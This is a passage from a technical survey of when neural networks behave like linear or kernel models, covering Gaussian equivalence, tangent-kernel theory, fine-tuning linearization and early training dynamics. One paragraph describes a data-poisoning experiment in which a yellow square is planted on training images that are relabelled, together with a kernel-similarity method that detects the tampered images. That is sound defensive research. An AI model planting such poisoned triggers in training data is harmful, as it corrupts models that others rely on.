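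The same decomposition holds inside a finite network. In the random features model, a two-layer network has N hidden units with random weights that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, compare the output of each hidden unit, σ(w·x), with

μ₀ + μ₁(w·x) + μ₂z,

where z is fresh standard normal noise for every unit and every input. The constants μ₀ and μ₁ are the first two Hermite coefficients of σ, and μ₂² is the rest of its variance. For ReLU they are 0.399, 0.5 and 0.301.

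The nonlinear part of a real unit is a fixed function of the input, not noise. But it is uncorrelated with every linear function of a Gaussian input. It is also nearly uncorrelated between units, because two random weight vectors have a correlation of only about 1/√d, which makes the correlation between the units' higher-degree parts almost zero. The real and surrogate hidden layers therefore have nearly the same means and covariances. By the Gaussian equivalence theorem, no other property of the hidden layer affects the training or test error in the limit in this setting.

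Hu and Lu prove this for Gaussian inputs with independent entries, Gaussian weights independent of the data, and n, N and d growing in fixed proportion. The target may be nonlinear but must depend on only one direction of the input. The loss must be convex and smooth, with a strongly convex penalty on the output weights, and the test-error result needs a further regularity condition on the limit. The activation function must also be odd, like tanh, which excludes ReLU. Hu and Lu call this last requirement a limitation of their proof, and their simulations support that view. With d = 200 and n = 600, the two models had very similar errors for both ReLU regression and tanh classification.

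Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, had already calculated the exact limiting test error for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), with inputs and weight vectors spread uniformly over a sphere. They found that the network learns only the linear part of the target. The nonlinear part, which they model as a random function with no preferred direction, remains in full in the test error and also disturbs the fit as random label noise would. Making the network wider doesn't change this as long as n stays proportional to d. They checked this by adding one of three terms, each with variance 0.5, to the linear target x₁. The terms were random label noise, (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁x₂/√2, and the resulting test errors were very close.

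The noise-like part of the hidden layer can cause large test error even when the target is exactly linear and the labels are noise-free. Mei and Montanari show that as the ridge penalty goes to zero, the test error diverges at N = n, where the network has just enough output weights to fit every training example. Ordinary linear regression on the raw inputs would recover the same target perfectly from d examples.

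It would be wrong to conclude from these theorems that the trained network has a perfect linear surrogate. They equate errors, not outputs. For output weights a and a matrix W with the hidden units' weight vectors as rows, the matching covariances give the fidelity of the best linear surrogate as

R² = μ₁²‖Wᵀa‖² / (μ₁²‖Wᵀa‖² + μ₂²‖a‖²).

If the output weights a are random, ‖Wᵀa‖² and ‖a‖² are about equal, and R² for ReLU is 0.73, the same as for a single unit. If each output weight is proportional to its unit's alignment with one fixed direction, ‖Wᵀa‖² is about 1 + N/d times ‖a‖², and R² rises to 0.85 for N = d and 0.97 for N = 10d.

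### How many samples each degree needs

With more data, a kernel method can fit more than the linear part. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out how much data this takes for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and kernels that are unchanged when all the inputs are rotated together. If the number of samples n lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ), where d is the input dimension and δ is a small positive number, kernel ridge regression does as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ, and no kernel method of this type does better. With more than d samples but far fewer than d², it therefore does only as well as the best linear function. Quadratic terms need more than d² samples, and cubic terms more than d³.

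These thresholds roughly match the number of coefficients. A cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 100 linear coefficients, 5,050 quadratic ones and 171,700 cubic ones. A rotation-invariant kernel treats all directions alike, so it has to estimate all the quadratic coefficients even when only the product x₁x₂ matters.

Width imposes a similar limit. With unlimited data, a random features model with width N between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ) fits a polynomial of degree ℓ. The neural tangent model, which Ghorbani and colleagues obtain by expanding the network to first order in its hidden-layer weights, fits a polynomial of degree ℓ + 1 at the same width. In their simulations with up to 100 input dimensions, random features models did no better than a constant prediction on a target that added half of the squared inputs and subtracted the other half. The tangent model learned this target but did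 no better than a constant prediction on the cubic target Σ(xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ).

The sample-size result also applies to infinitely wide, fully connected deep networks with independent Gaussian weights, as long as their tangent kernel describes them throughout training. That kernel is rotation-invariant at any depth, so extra layers in this regime do not lower the number of samples needed for a quadratic target.

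### Where fixed features fall behind

The thresholds above apply to particular kinds of features, and a better choice of fixed features might do better. *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks and linear methods* (Wu and Long, 2022) analyses how well linear combinations of any m fixed functions of the input can approximate two-layer networks. "Linear methods" in the title therefore means methods that are linear in the features, which can be arbitrarily nonlinear in the input. A linear surrogate is a very restricted case in which the features are the raw inputs.

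The main tool is the spectrum of a kernel. Suppose the function to approximate is a single unit σ(v·x) with a random direction v. As in principal component analysis, the best m features are the top m eigenfunctions of the kernel that averages σ(v·x)σ(v·x′) over v. The average squared error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, so if the eigenvalues decay slowly, no fixed set of m features can work well.

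For ReLU the Hermite coefficients give approximate values for this error. The table applies to 100 input dimensions and units without a bias.

| Number of fixed features | What they span | Share of a ReLU unit's variance left over |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | constant and linear functions | 27% |
| 5,150 | the same, plus quadratic | 3% |
| 4.4 million | the same, plus degree 4 | 1.4% |

Cubic functions are absent because ReLU has no degree-3 part. A neural network whose weights can be adjusted needs only one unit to reach zero error.

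Wu and Long prove a general lower bound for ReLU of m^(−3/(d−1)), times a factor that shrinks only polynomially with d. At d = 100, halving this bound takes 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) times as many features. For two-layer networks, earlier work gives an upper bound on the squared error of a constant over m, so doubling the width halves that upper bound.

The result is quite different for smooth activation functions. Wu and Long put the inputs on a sphere of radius 1 and limit the size of the hidden units' weights and biases to r. With r = 1 and suitably bounded derivatives, m fixed features achieve an error of at most d/m, and these features can be polynomials. Neural networks regain their advantage when r grows as a power of d, and for the arctangent any exponent above 1/2 is enough.

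The power 1/2 arises because, on this sphere, a weight vector of length r gives a hidden unit's input a standard deviation of r/√d. If d = 100 and r = 1, the standard deviation is 0.1, and arctan is so nearly straight over this range that a linear surrogate for the unit has an R² above 0.999. If r = 100, the standard deviation is 10 and the unit is almost a step function. ReLU has no comparable near-linear regime because its kink at zero has the same shape at every scale.

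Wu and Long show how much harder it is to represent the nonlinear remainder of a ReLU unit when the features can't adapt to the target. This is consistent with the result of Ghorbani and colleagues. However, Wu and Long's result concerns which functions a network can represent, and doesn't show that training would find them.

### Depth, and linearity as a pathology

Depth can also produce near-linear layers, because different inputs become nearly parallel as they pass through a deep random ReLU network. This is almost the opposite of El Karoui's setting, where different inputs are nearly orthogonal.

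Because ReLU outputs are never negative, the hidden states of different inputs become more similar with depth. In a very wide network without biases and with the standard ReLU initialization (weight variance of 2 divided by the number of units feeding into the layer), two inputs at right angles have hidden states with a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. A random unit in the first layer has a 50% chance of being on for one of the two inputs and off for the other. The chance falls to 16% after ten layers and about 3% after a hundred. Once nearly every unit is either on for all inputs or off for all inputs, the layer multiplies them all by nearly the same matrix.

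Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, analyses this for random networks of finite width. He measures the sensitivity of a network by the amount that it amplifies small noise in the input relative to the variation between inputs. One ReLU layer multiplies the sensitivity by approximately

(1 − E[m₊m₋]/v)^(−1/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average sizes, over the data, of the positive and negative parts of a unit's input, v is the variance of the previous layer's states, and E averages over units and random weights. If a unit's input always has the same sign, either m₊ or m₋ is zero. If this is true of every unit, the factor is 1 and the layer is linear on the data. For units with Gaussian inputs centred on zero, the factor is 1.21, whose square is the 1.47 that Philipp's coefficient gives for a single ReLU.

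The growth factor is never below 1, so sensitivity never falls with depth. Labatie derives two possible outcomes. If sensitivity grows exponentially, the spread of the hidden states shrinks towards zero relative to their length. This result relies on an assumption about their distribution that his simulations support. If the growth factor instead approaches 1 and the rescaled states keep bounded moments, each further layer becomes arbitrarily close to a linear map, which he calls pseudo-linearity. The variance of the hidden states also concentrates in one direction. His simulated networks, with 200 layers of 512 units, showed the second outcome.

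He considers this a pathology because the later layers receive essentially one feature of the input, whatever the task requires. A linear surrogate for one of those layers would be very accurate, but only because the earlier layers have discarded most of the information. A single matrix would not necessarily fit the whole network, since the surviving feature may be a nonlinear function of the original input.

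Common design choices prevent this outcome. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each unit's input to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, which keeps ReLU's kink in the middle of the distribution. In a plain feedforward network, batch normalization makes sensitivity explode instead, but Labatie finds that skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, prevent this. With both, sensitivity grows as a power of depth, and in simulations with 500 such blocks the hidden states still varied in many directions. His explanation of how layers become linear therefore has little bearing on networks designed to be trainable.

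### Structured data and trained weights

El Karoui doubted that real data would meet his conditions, which imply that all the input vectors have nearly the same length and are almost orthogonal to each other. He recommends checking this by plotting one histogram of ‖xᵢ‖²/d and another of xᵢ·xⱼ/d for different inputs. Unless the first concentrates around one value and the second around zero, the theory is unlikely to help.

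The number of features in a dataset can be a poor guide to how close its inputs are to orthogonal. For inputs with mean zero and covariance C, the typical cosine between two of them is about √tr(C²)/tr(C). With 1,000 independent directions of equal variance this is 0.03, but if ten directions share all the variance equally it is 0.32, however many features the data have. If all the inputs lie on a circle in a 1,000-dimensional space, their cosines range from −1 to 1, and a nonlinear kernel stays nonlinear.

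A kernel method can pick up curved structure in data with thousands of columns, even when there is noise around it. In *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010), El Karoui considers data made of a signal plus high-dimensional noise. He shows that for the Gaussian kernel, which decreases exponentially with squared distance, the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix that belong to well-separated eigenvalues converge to those of the signal alone. Intuitively, the noise adds almost the same amount to every squared distance between two points, which multiplies all the off-diagonal entries of the matrix by almost the same factor.

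Recent work also looks beyond sample sizes n proportional to d. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) treats kernel matrices in which n grows as a power of d. Gaussian equivalence seems to fail more easily in this setting. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) identifies failures for random features under quadratic scaling, where the result depends on more than the features' means and covariances.

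Training the hidden weights is a more basic exception, because it makes them depend on the data, and Hu and Lu's result requires weights that are independent of it. Even one large gradient step can break the equivalence. Ghorbani and colleagues gave each hidden unit a weight vector along a randomly chosen coordinate axis and fitted only the output weights. These axes suit the cubic target, which is a sum of functions of single coordinates. The test error fell well below that of a constant prediction, although the tangent model had failed on the same target. The researchers chose the axes knowing the target, so the experiment doesn't show that gradient descent would find them, but it does show that the tangent model failed because of its random directions and not because of the two-layer architecture.

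## Theory: wide networks that become linear in their weights

The tangent model in Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations is a first-order expansion of a network in its weights. A network usually diverges from this expansion as its weights change during training, but in a large family of networks the difference shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider.

### The tangent kernel

Write f(w; x) for the output of a network with weights w on input x, and w₀ for the weights before training. The first-order expansion is

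f_lin(w; x) = f(w₀; x) + ∇f(w₀; x)·(w − w₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The tangent kernel measures the similarity between two inputs x and z by the inner product of their gradients:

K(x, z) = ∇f(w; x)·∇f(w; z).

To first order, a small training step that raises the output at x changes the output at z in proportion to K(x, z).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler discovered in 2018 that this kernel stays constant during the training of certain infinitely wide networks. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, point out that the kernel is constant in w exactly when the network is linear in w. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so its kernel is constant. The converse is less obvious, because a constant K(x, x) only fixes the length of the gradient, and its direction could still change. For example, a point's distance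 from the origin isn't linear, but its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the origin, where the function has a kink. By a known theorem, a function that is smooth over the whole weight space and has a gradient of constant length must be linear.

How close a network is to linear in its weights depends on H, the Hessian of its output with respect to those weights. If the spectral norm of H is at most ε throughout a ball of radius R around w₀, Taylor's theorem bounds the error of the first-order expansion around w₀ by ½εR² in that ball.

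### Why width removes curvature

Liu and colleagues begin with one hidden layer of m units and a single number x as input:

f(w; x) = (1/√m)·Σᵢ vᵢσ(wᵢx).

The output weights vᵢ are fixed at 1 or −1, the hidden weights wᵢ start as independent standard normal numbers, and σ is a smooth activation function such as tanh. Each hidden weight affects only one unit, so the Hessian is diagonal. The derivatives are

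∂f/∂wᵢ = vᵢσ′(wᵢx)·x/√m and Hᵢᵢ = vᵢσ″(wᵢx)·x²/√m.

In a network of width m, the entries of the gradient and the nonzero entries of the Hessian are of order 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of m squares, each of order 1/m, so it stays of order 1 at any width. The Hessian is diagonal, so its spectral norm is the largest absolute value among its entries, which falls as 1/√m.

This comes down to the difference between the length of a vector and its largest entry. The derivatives of f with respect to the hidden units' outputs form the vector v/√m. When m = 10,000, every entry is 0.01 or −0.01, and yet the length is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. The length controls the gradient, while the largest entry controls the Hessian. (The paper's formula for the units' second derivatives has σ′ where it should have σ″, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

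For tanh, the largest value of |σ″| is 0.77, and the average of σ′(w)² over standard normal weights is 0.464. The table uses these values for the input x = 1 and a ball of radius 1.

| Width m | Length of the gradient at the start | Spectral norm of H, at most | Error of the expansion, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.68 | 0.077 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | about 0.68 | 0.0077 | 0.0038 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.68 | 0.00077 | 0.00038 |

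At width 10,000, moving the weights a distance of 1 can change the linearized output by 0.68, with an error of at most 0.0038, or about 0.6% of that change. Moving them a distance of 10 can change it by 6.8, with an error of at most 0.38, or about 6%.

We can see the same thing by moving each of the 10,000 weights by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, which moves the weight vector a distance of 1. Each unit adds about 0.00006 to the output, and because these contributions all have the same sign, they add up to about 0.6. Each unit's curvature changes its contribution by at most 0.0000004, so the total error from curvature is at most 0.004.

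The radius can't shrink as the network gets wider. In this example the gradient is never longer than 1, so raising the output by 1 means moving the weights a distance of at least 1. The linearity has to come from the falling curvature, because the error bound depends on the total distance the weights move, which stays of order 1. Some researchers instead attribute the linearity to "lazy training", meaning that the weights hardly move, but Liu and colleagues object that this is true only of the individual weights.

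They contrast this with a criterion from earlier work by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, which says that the kernel stays nearly constant if

(distance of the output from its target) × ‖H‖ / ‖∇f‖²

is much less than 1. One can meet this criterion with a network of any width by starting its output at zero and multiplying the output by a large constant. The wide network in the example meets it without any such multiplication: if the output starts a distance of 1 from its target, the criterion is at most about 0.017 at width 10,000.

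The factor 1/√m in the definition of the network is still essential. If it were 1/m, the Hessian's norm and the squared gradient length would both fall as 1/m. The bound on the criterion would then be about 1.7 at every width, so extra width would not guarantee linearity.

### Deeper networks, nonlinear outputs and bottlenecks

Liu and colleagues extend the argument to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activation functions, random Gaussian weights and an output that is a plain weighted sum of the last hidden layer. If the narrowest hidden layer has width m, the Hessian's norm is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, throughout a ball of any fixed radius.

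Zhu, Liu and Belkin (2022), in *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture*, extend the theory to networks without regular layers. Units can be connected in any pattern without loops, and the width m is the smallest number of inputs to any unit beyond the first layer. The depth is fixed, and no unit may have more inputs than some power of m. In an experiment, they randomly deleted half the connections in a small, densely connected network and trained it on ten images. As the width increased from 2 to 4,096, the relative change in the tangent kernel fell roughly as 1/√m.

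Their bound is much less useful for deep networks of realistic width. With L layers of weights, the error bound grows as R^(L²+2)/√m, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For three layers the exponent is 11, so doubling the radius R multiplies the bound by 2,048, and the network would have to be about four million times wider to offset that. The theorem describes the limit of infinite width, so the error in a particular deep network has to be measured to know whether it is small.

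A nonlinear function φ applied to the output breaks the result. By the chain rule, the Hessian of φ(f) is

φ″(f)·∇f∇fᵀ + φ′(f)·H.

The second term vanishes with width, but the norm of the first, |φ″(f)|·‖∇f‖², stays of order 1. For example, a classifier's scores can be nearly linear in the weights while the probabilities computed from them are not. Liu and colleagues showed this by training networks of 30 to a million hidden units on 60 data points. The tangent kernel of the scores changed less during training as the width grew, but the kernel of the probabilities changed substantially at every width.

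Gradient descent can still work well without linearity. Liu and colleagues prove that it reduces the squared training error of a sufficiently wide network with a nonlinear output φ to zero exponentially fast, provided that the slope of φ stays bounded away from zero.

Hidden units also apply a nonlinear function to their inputs, which makes each unit's output nonlinear in the weights. They don't cause the same problem because the next layer sums many such units, each with a small weight, and that sum is nearly linear in the weights.

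This averaging fails if the whole signal passes through a bottleneck layer of one unit, because the rest of the network is then a nonlinear function of a single number, much like φ above. For an example with quadratic activation functions, Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian's norm stays above a positive constant with high probability, however wide the other layers are. In their experiments, the other layers were 10,000 units wide, and widening the bottleneck from 3 to 1,000 units reduced the kernel's change roughly as one over the square root of the bottleneck's width. Zhu and colleagues show that a few units with very few inputs don't cause this failure if there are many well-connected units alongside them.

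### A kernel machine, and why it is curved in the inputs

Gradient descent on the linearized network changes the weights only by adding multiples of the gradients at the training inputs xᵢ, and these gradients stay fixed. After training, w − w₀ is therefore a sum Σᵢ aᵢ∇f(w₀; xᵢ), and substituting this into the expansion gives

f_lin(x) = f(w₀; x) + Σᵢ aᵢK(xᵢ, x).

The sum is the prediction of a kernel method, which Belkin (2021) calls a kernel machine in *Fit without fear*. Each training example adds aᵢK(xᵢ, x) to the output, and the untrained network adds f(w₀; x).

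The result can be far from linear in x. For the wide tanh network above, the kernel is

K(x, z) = xz·E[σ′(wx)σ′(wz)],

where E averages over the random weights. Suppose there is one training example, at x = 1, and training raises the output there by 1. The output at any other x then rises by K(1, x)/K(1, 1), which is 1.38 at x = 2 and 1.70 at x = 10. A function linear in x with no constant term would have risen by 2 and 10.

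This surrogate explains a prediction through the training examples that influenced it, and has no fixed coefficient for each input feature. It would be linear in the inputs only if f(w₀; x) were linear in x and the tangent kernel were close to a plain inner product of the inputs.

### How finite networks compare

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested the approximation on networks of ordinary size in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021). They assigned various artificial labels to photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset, then trained three networks and their linearizations around the initial weights: a multilayer perceptron, the small convolutional network LeNet, and ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network.

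For one set of tasks, the labels were the signs of the eigenfunctions of the network's initial tangent kernel. Both the networks and their linearizations did worse on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, so the kernel correctly predicted which tasks were harder. But the linearized models did much better overall. On the 400th eigenfunction, the linearized ResNet18 reached 92.8% test accuracy, compared with 64.7% for the real network. The comparison favours the linearized model because the labels came from its kernel.

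The networks did better than their linearizations on other tasks, including some in which a flat boundary separated the two classes. Some networks had a large advantage in telling the first five CIFAR10 classes from the other five, but mostly with larger training sets. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observed that the weights move further when there are more examples to fit, which makes the first-order expansion less accurate.

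They also found that the tangent kernel of a real network becomes more aligned with the labels during training. This helps the network fit the training data quickly, but the effect on test accuracy depends on the task. For the 400th-eigenfunction task, they linearized the trained ResNet18 around its final weights and trained the linearized model on the same labels. It fitted the labels much faster than the original linearization did, but its test accuracy was only 57.8%.

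These comparisons measure accuracy, not fidelity. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured fidelity more directly in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. They computed the kernel from the trained network's gradients, summed it over the output classes and normalized it so that every input had a similarity of 1 with itself. They then fitted a kernel machine to the network's training labels. Unlike the first-order expansion around w₀, this surrogate takes its kernel from the final weights and its coefficients from a separate fit.

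The main measure was Kendall's τ, computed from the probabilities that the network and the surrogate gave to the correct class. Without ties, τ is the share of input pairs that the two models rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, τ was 0.776, so the models ranked about 89% of pairs the same way. For BERT-base, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, it was 0.78 in one set of results and 0.81 in another. In both cases, the surrogate's test accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's.

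This is good agreement, but τ doesn't measure the size of the errors, so it can't be read as an R². The choice of measure also affects which kernel looks best. For BERT-base, a kernel built only from the last hidden layer had a τ of 0.52, compared with 0.81 for the tangent kernel. But the last-layer kernel scored higher, 0.91 against 0.67, on a measure of whether the surrogate and the network make the same mistakes.

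These surrogates are harder to read as explanations than a short list of influential examples. Engel and colleagues never found a small number of training examples dominating a prediction, and they attribute this partly to the normalization. They warn that showing only the top few examples may be misleading.

The similarities can be useful even when the surrogate's fidelity is lower. In one test, the researchers put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and relabelled them as a chosen class. They flagged a test image as tampered with if at least three of its five most similar training images had been tampered with. With the tangent kernel, this method caught all the tampered test images with almost no false alarms, although τ was only 0.64 on clean images and 0.57 on tampered ones.

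Computing the kernel exactly took 389 hours for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT-base. Randomly projecting the gradients to 10,240 dimensions cut this to about an hour for ResNet18 and 22 minutes for BERT-base, while τ fell only to 0.74 and 0.80, respectively.

### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and often changes them only slightly, so a first-order expansion around the pretrained weights is more likely to be accurate. Its accuracy in practice depends on the model and on how one measures the error.

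*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if the network's width and hidden dimension are large enough. The proof covers networks that include transformer decoders, the building blocks of most language models. It extends the earlier results to pretrained weights, but still applies only to sufficiently wide networks.

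In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) try to make fine-tuning more linear by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They prove a bound on the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models. The bound grows with training time and contains a term that remains even if the network is exactly linear in its weights, so the measurements are more informative than the bound.

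They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, with LoRA, which trains small low-rank matrices added to the existing weights. The two tasks in the table are judging grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). "Output distance" is the length of the vector of differences between the two models' outputs.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: output distance | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: output distance | SST-2: accuracy |
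|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of λ = 10 reduced the distance by 24% on CoLA and 17% on SST-2 with little loss of accuracy. But a small penalty made the SST-2 model less linear than no penalty did. The remaining gap may also be large. At λ = 10, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on SST-2 was 0.43. If this is an average per example, it exceeds the divergence between a prediction of 90% and one of 50%, which is 0.37.

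Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the kernel's spectrum to predict how well fine-tuning will work. They add a small constant to the largest and smallest eigenvalues, take the ratio of the largest to the smallest, and find that tasks with a lower ratio tend to have higher accuracy. The ratio is less helpful for choosing which weights to train on a given task. On Yelp reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 across the choices they tried, but accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. They argue that only choices with the same type and number of weights are comparable.

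*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) reports much smaller errors for a first-order expansion, with relative errors of 0.5% for in-context learning, 1.0% for CIFAR-10 and 2.4% for modular arithmetic. Its experiments include language models of up to 34 billion parameters. (The "kernel surrogate" in the title is a different model, which predicts a model's performance from the set of tasks used to train it.) A small relative error is easier to achieve when the outputs hardly change. If fine-tuning moves an output from 10 to 10.1, a surrogate that ignores fine-tuning is off by only about 1% of the output, but it misses the whole effect of fine-tuning. Linearity is therefore better tested by comparing the error with the change in output.

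*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares ordinary and linearized fine-tuning of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Ordinary fine-tuning was always more accurate, but the gap was smaller for larger models. The paper suggests that larger models stay closer to their tangent approximation, although a smaller gap in accuracy doesn't establish that the outputs of the model and its approximation agree more closely.

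Linearity in the weights is useful for combining fine-tuned models. If one task changes the weights by δ₁ and another by δ₂, a model that is exactly linear in its weights responds to both with

f(w₀ + δ₁ + δ₂) = f(w₀) + ∇f·δ₁ + ∇f·δ₂,

so the effects of the two changes simply add. Researchers call this way of combining models task arithmetic, and *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes linearization as central to it because it makes the combinations more predictable. Adding the changes doesn't guarantee that the combined model does both tasks well, since δ₂ may also alter the outputs on the first task's inputs. For that, ∇f·δ₂ has to be close to zero on those inputs.

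## Theory and controlled experiment: near-linear behaviour early in training

A wide network that stays linear in its weights behaves like a kernel method, and on high-dimensional data many kernels are nearly linear in the inputs. Together, these facts suggest that gradient descent should at first produce a nearly linear function of the inputs. Hu, Xiao and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020). Their proof also covers networks much narrower than tangent-kernel theory usually requires.

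### The linear model that training imitates

The network has d inputs and m hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√m)·Σᵣ vᵣφ(wᵣ·x/√d).

The hidden weights start as independent standard normal numbers and the output weights as 1 or −1. The units come in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the output is exactly zero before training. Gradient descent then reduces the squared error on n examples, whose labels lie between −1 and 1. The activation function φ can be ReLU or any function with bounded first and second derivatives.

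The conditions on the inputs are close to El Karoui's, except that the independent random variables used to generate each input must have light tails. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix average 1.

If gradient descent changes only the hidden weights, the matching linear model is

f_lin(x) = β·(ζx, ν)/√d.

Here ζ is the average of φ′ over standard normal inputs, the same gain that appears in the closed-form surrogate, and ν is a constant that supplies the intercept. One trains β from zero on the same data with the same learning rate η. Suppose n and m both exceed a constant times d^(1+α) for some α between 0 and 1/4. Then, with high probability, the mean squared difference between the two models on the training data stays below a negative power of d for the first

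T = c·d·log(d)/η

steps, where c is a constant. A similar bound holds for new inputs from the same distribution, if one caps each squared difference at 1.

This is a stronger claim than that a good linear fit exists. One can run the linear model without training the network, and it approximates the network's output at every early training step.

However, the bound limits the absolute error, not R². If the label is the sign of x₁x₂, it has no linear trend, so both models' outputs stay near zero and agree only for that reason. The network's small outputs could still be mostly nonlinear.

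### Why the proof needs the spectral norm

The proof compares two n by n kernel matrices. The network's tangent kernel for the hidden weights has entries

Θᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ/d) × (average over units of φ′(wᵣ·xᵢ/√d)·φ′(wᵣ·xⱼ/√d)),

and the linear model's kernel is

Θ_lin = (ζ²XXᵀ + ν²11ᵀ)/d.

As in El Karoui's theorem, the kernel is nearly linear off the diagonal because different inputs are nearly orthogonal. A random unit receives nearly independent values from two such inputs, so the average product of the derivatives is close to ζ². The remaining errors are of order 1/d, and the ν² term accounts for their average.

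The diagonal entries differ by more. For ReLU, they are about 1/2 in the tangent kernel and 1/4 in the linear one, however large d is. But the diagonal matrix of these differences has a spectral norm of only about 1/4, while that of Θ_lin is of order n/d. This is one reason the theorem needs many more examples than input dimensions.

Hu and colleagues prove that the spectral norm of Θ − Θ_lin is at most of order n/d^(1+α), which is a factor of d^α smaller than the spectral norm of Θ_lin. The Frobenius norm of the difference, which does not depend on the signs of the entries, is at least of order n/d. In a simulation with 10,000 examples and 20,000 units, the spectral norm of the difference fell as d^(−1.26), while its Frobenius norm fell only as d^(−0.72).

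The proof needs something that falls faster than 1/d. A gradient step on the linear model multiplies the vector of training errors by I − ηΘ_lin/n. If the network's kernel differs from Θ_lin by at most ε in spectral norm, each step pushes the two models' outputs apart by at most about ηε/n per example (in root mean square). After T steps this adds up to

c·log(d)·εd/n.

With ε = n/d^(1+α), the total is c·log(d)/d^α, which goes to zero as d grows. A Frobenius bound could give ε = n/d at best, and the total would then be c·log(d), which is useless for labels no larger than 1.

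The tangent kernel also changes as the weights move, so the proof has to show that it stays within ε of Θ_lin for the whole period. Because the period is short, this requires less width than the usual tangent-kernel results require. The kernel can change substantially later in training without affecting the theorem.

### How long "early" lasts

T is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate doubles the number of early steps. A better way to measure the period is by how far the linear model gets. In an input direction with variance λ, its remaining error after t steps is roughly

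exp(−ηζ²λt/d)

times the original. If every eigenvalue of the input covariance stays above a positive constant, the linear model has nearly converged by step T, and the network is then close to the best linear fit to the labels. A direction with variance 0.01 takes a hundred times as long as one with variance 1. On data with many such directions, the theorem's guarantee may run out while the linear model is still learning.

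Hu and colleagues checked this on a network with 50 Gaussian inputs and 256 hidden units with erf activation (an S-shaped function like tanh). The labels were the signs of another network's outputs. For the first 1,000 steps, the losses of the network and the linear model were indistinguishable. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network continued to learn. The difference between their outputs was smaller when the input dimension d was larger.

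When the output weights are also trained, the imitating model needs one more feature, which depends on the length of x and so is not linear in x. Different inputs have nearly the same length in high dimensions, so this feature often makes no visible difference, and for erf it vanishes. It matters if the labels depend on length. For example, a ReLU network trained on the target ‖x‖/√d + ReLU(a·x) followed the full model much more closely than it followed one without the length feature. The proof also requires greater width when both layers are trained, above d^(2+α).

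### Deeper and convolutional networks

For deeper networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Hu and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four hidden layers, to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10. They shrank the images to 8 by 8 pixels in three colours (192 inputs). Both networks' test losses were almost identical to the linear model's for about the first 1,000 steps. They also split the test errors into a part that a linear function of the inputs could remove and a remainder. The networks began to reduce the remainder only after those 1,000 steps.

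At full size, with 3,072 inputs, the fully connected network still agreed very well with the linear model, but the convolutional network's agreement ended sooner. Both networks agreed well with the linear model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

The only convolutional case that the paper analyses mathematically may explain the exception. For an infinitely wide network with a single one-dimensional convolutional layer and no pooling, the tangent kernel is close to linear if each filter has somewhat more than √d weights. A common 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, which is more than √192 (about 14) but less than √3072 (about 55). This is only suggestive, because the four-layer network differs greatly from the network in that analysis.

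All these experiments used a small learning rate to make the early phase easy to observe. They also subtracted the untrained network's output, removing the random and generally nonlinear function that an ordinary network starts with.

### How much early accuracy a linear classifier explains

The theorem came after an experimental finding by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The researchers asked to what extent a linear classifier could account for a network's success at predicting a binary label Y.

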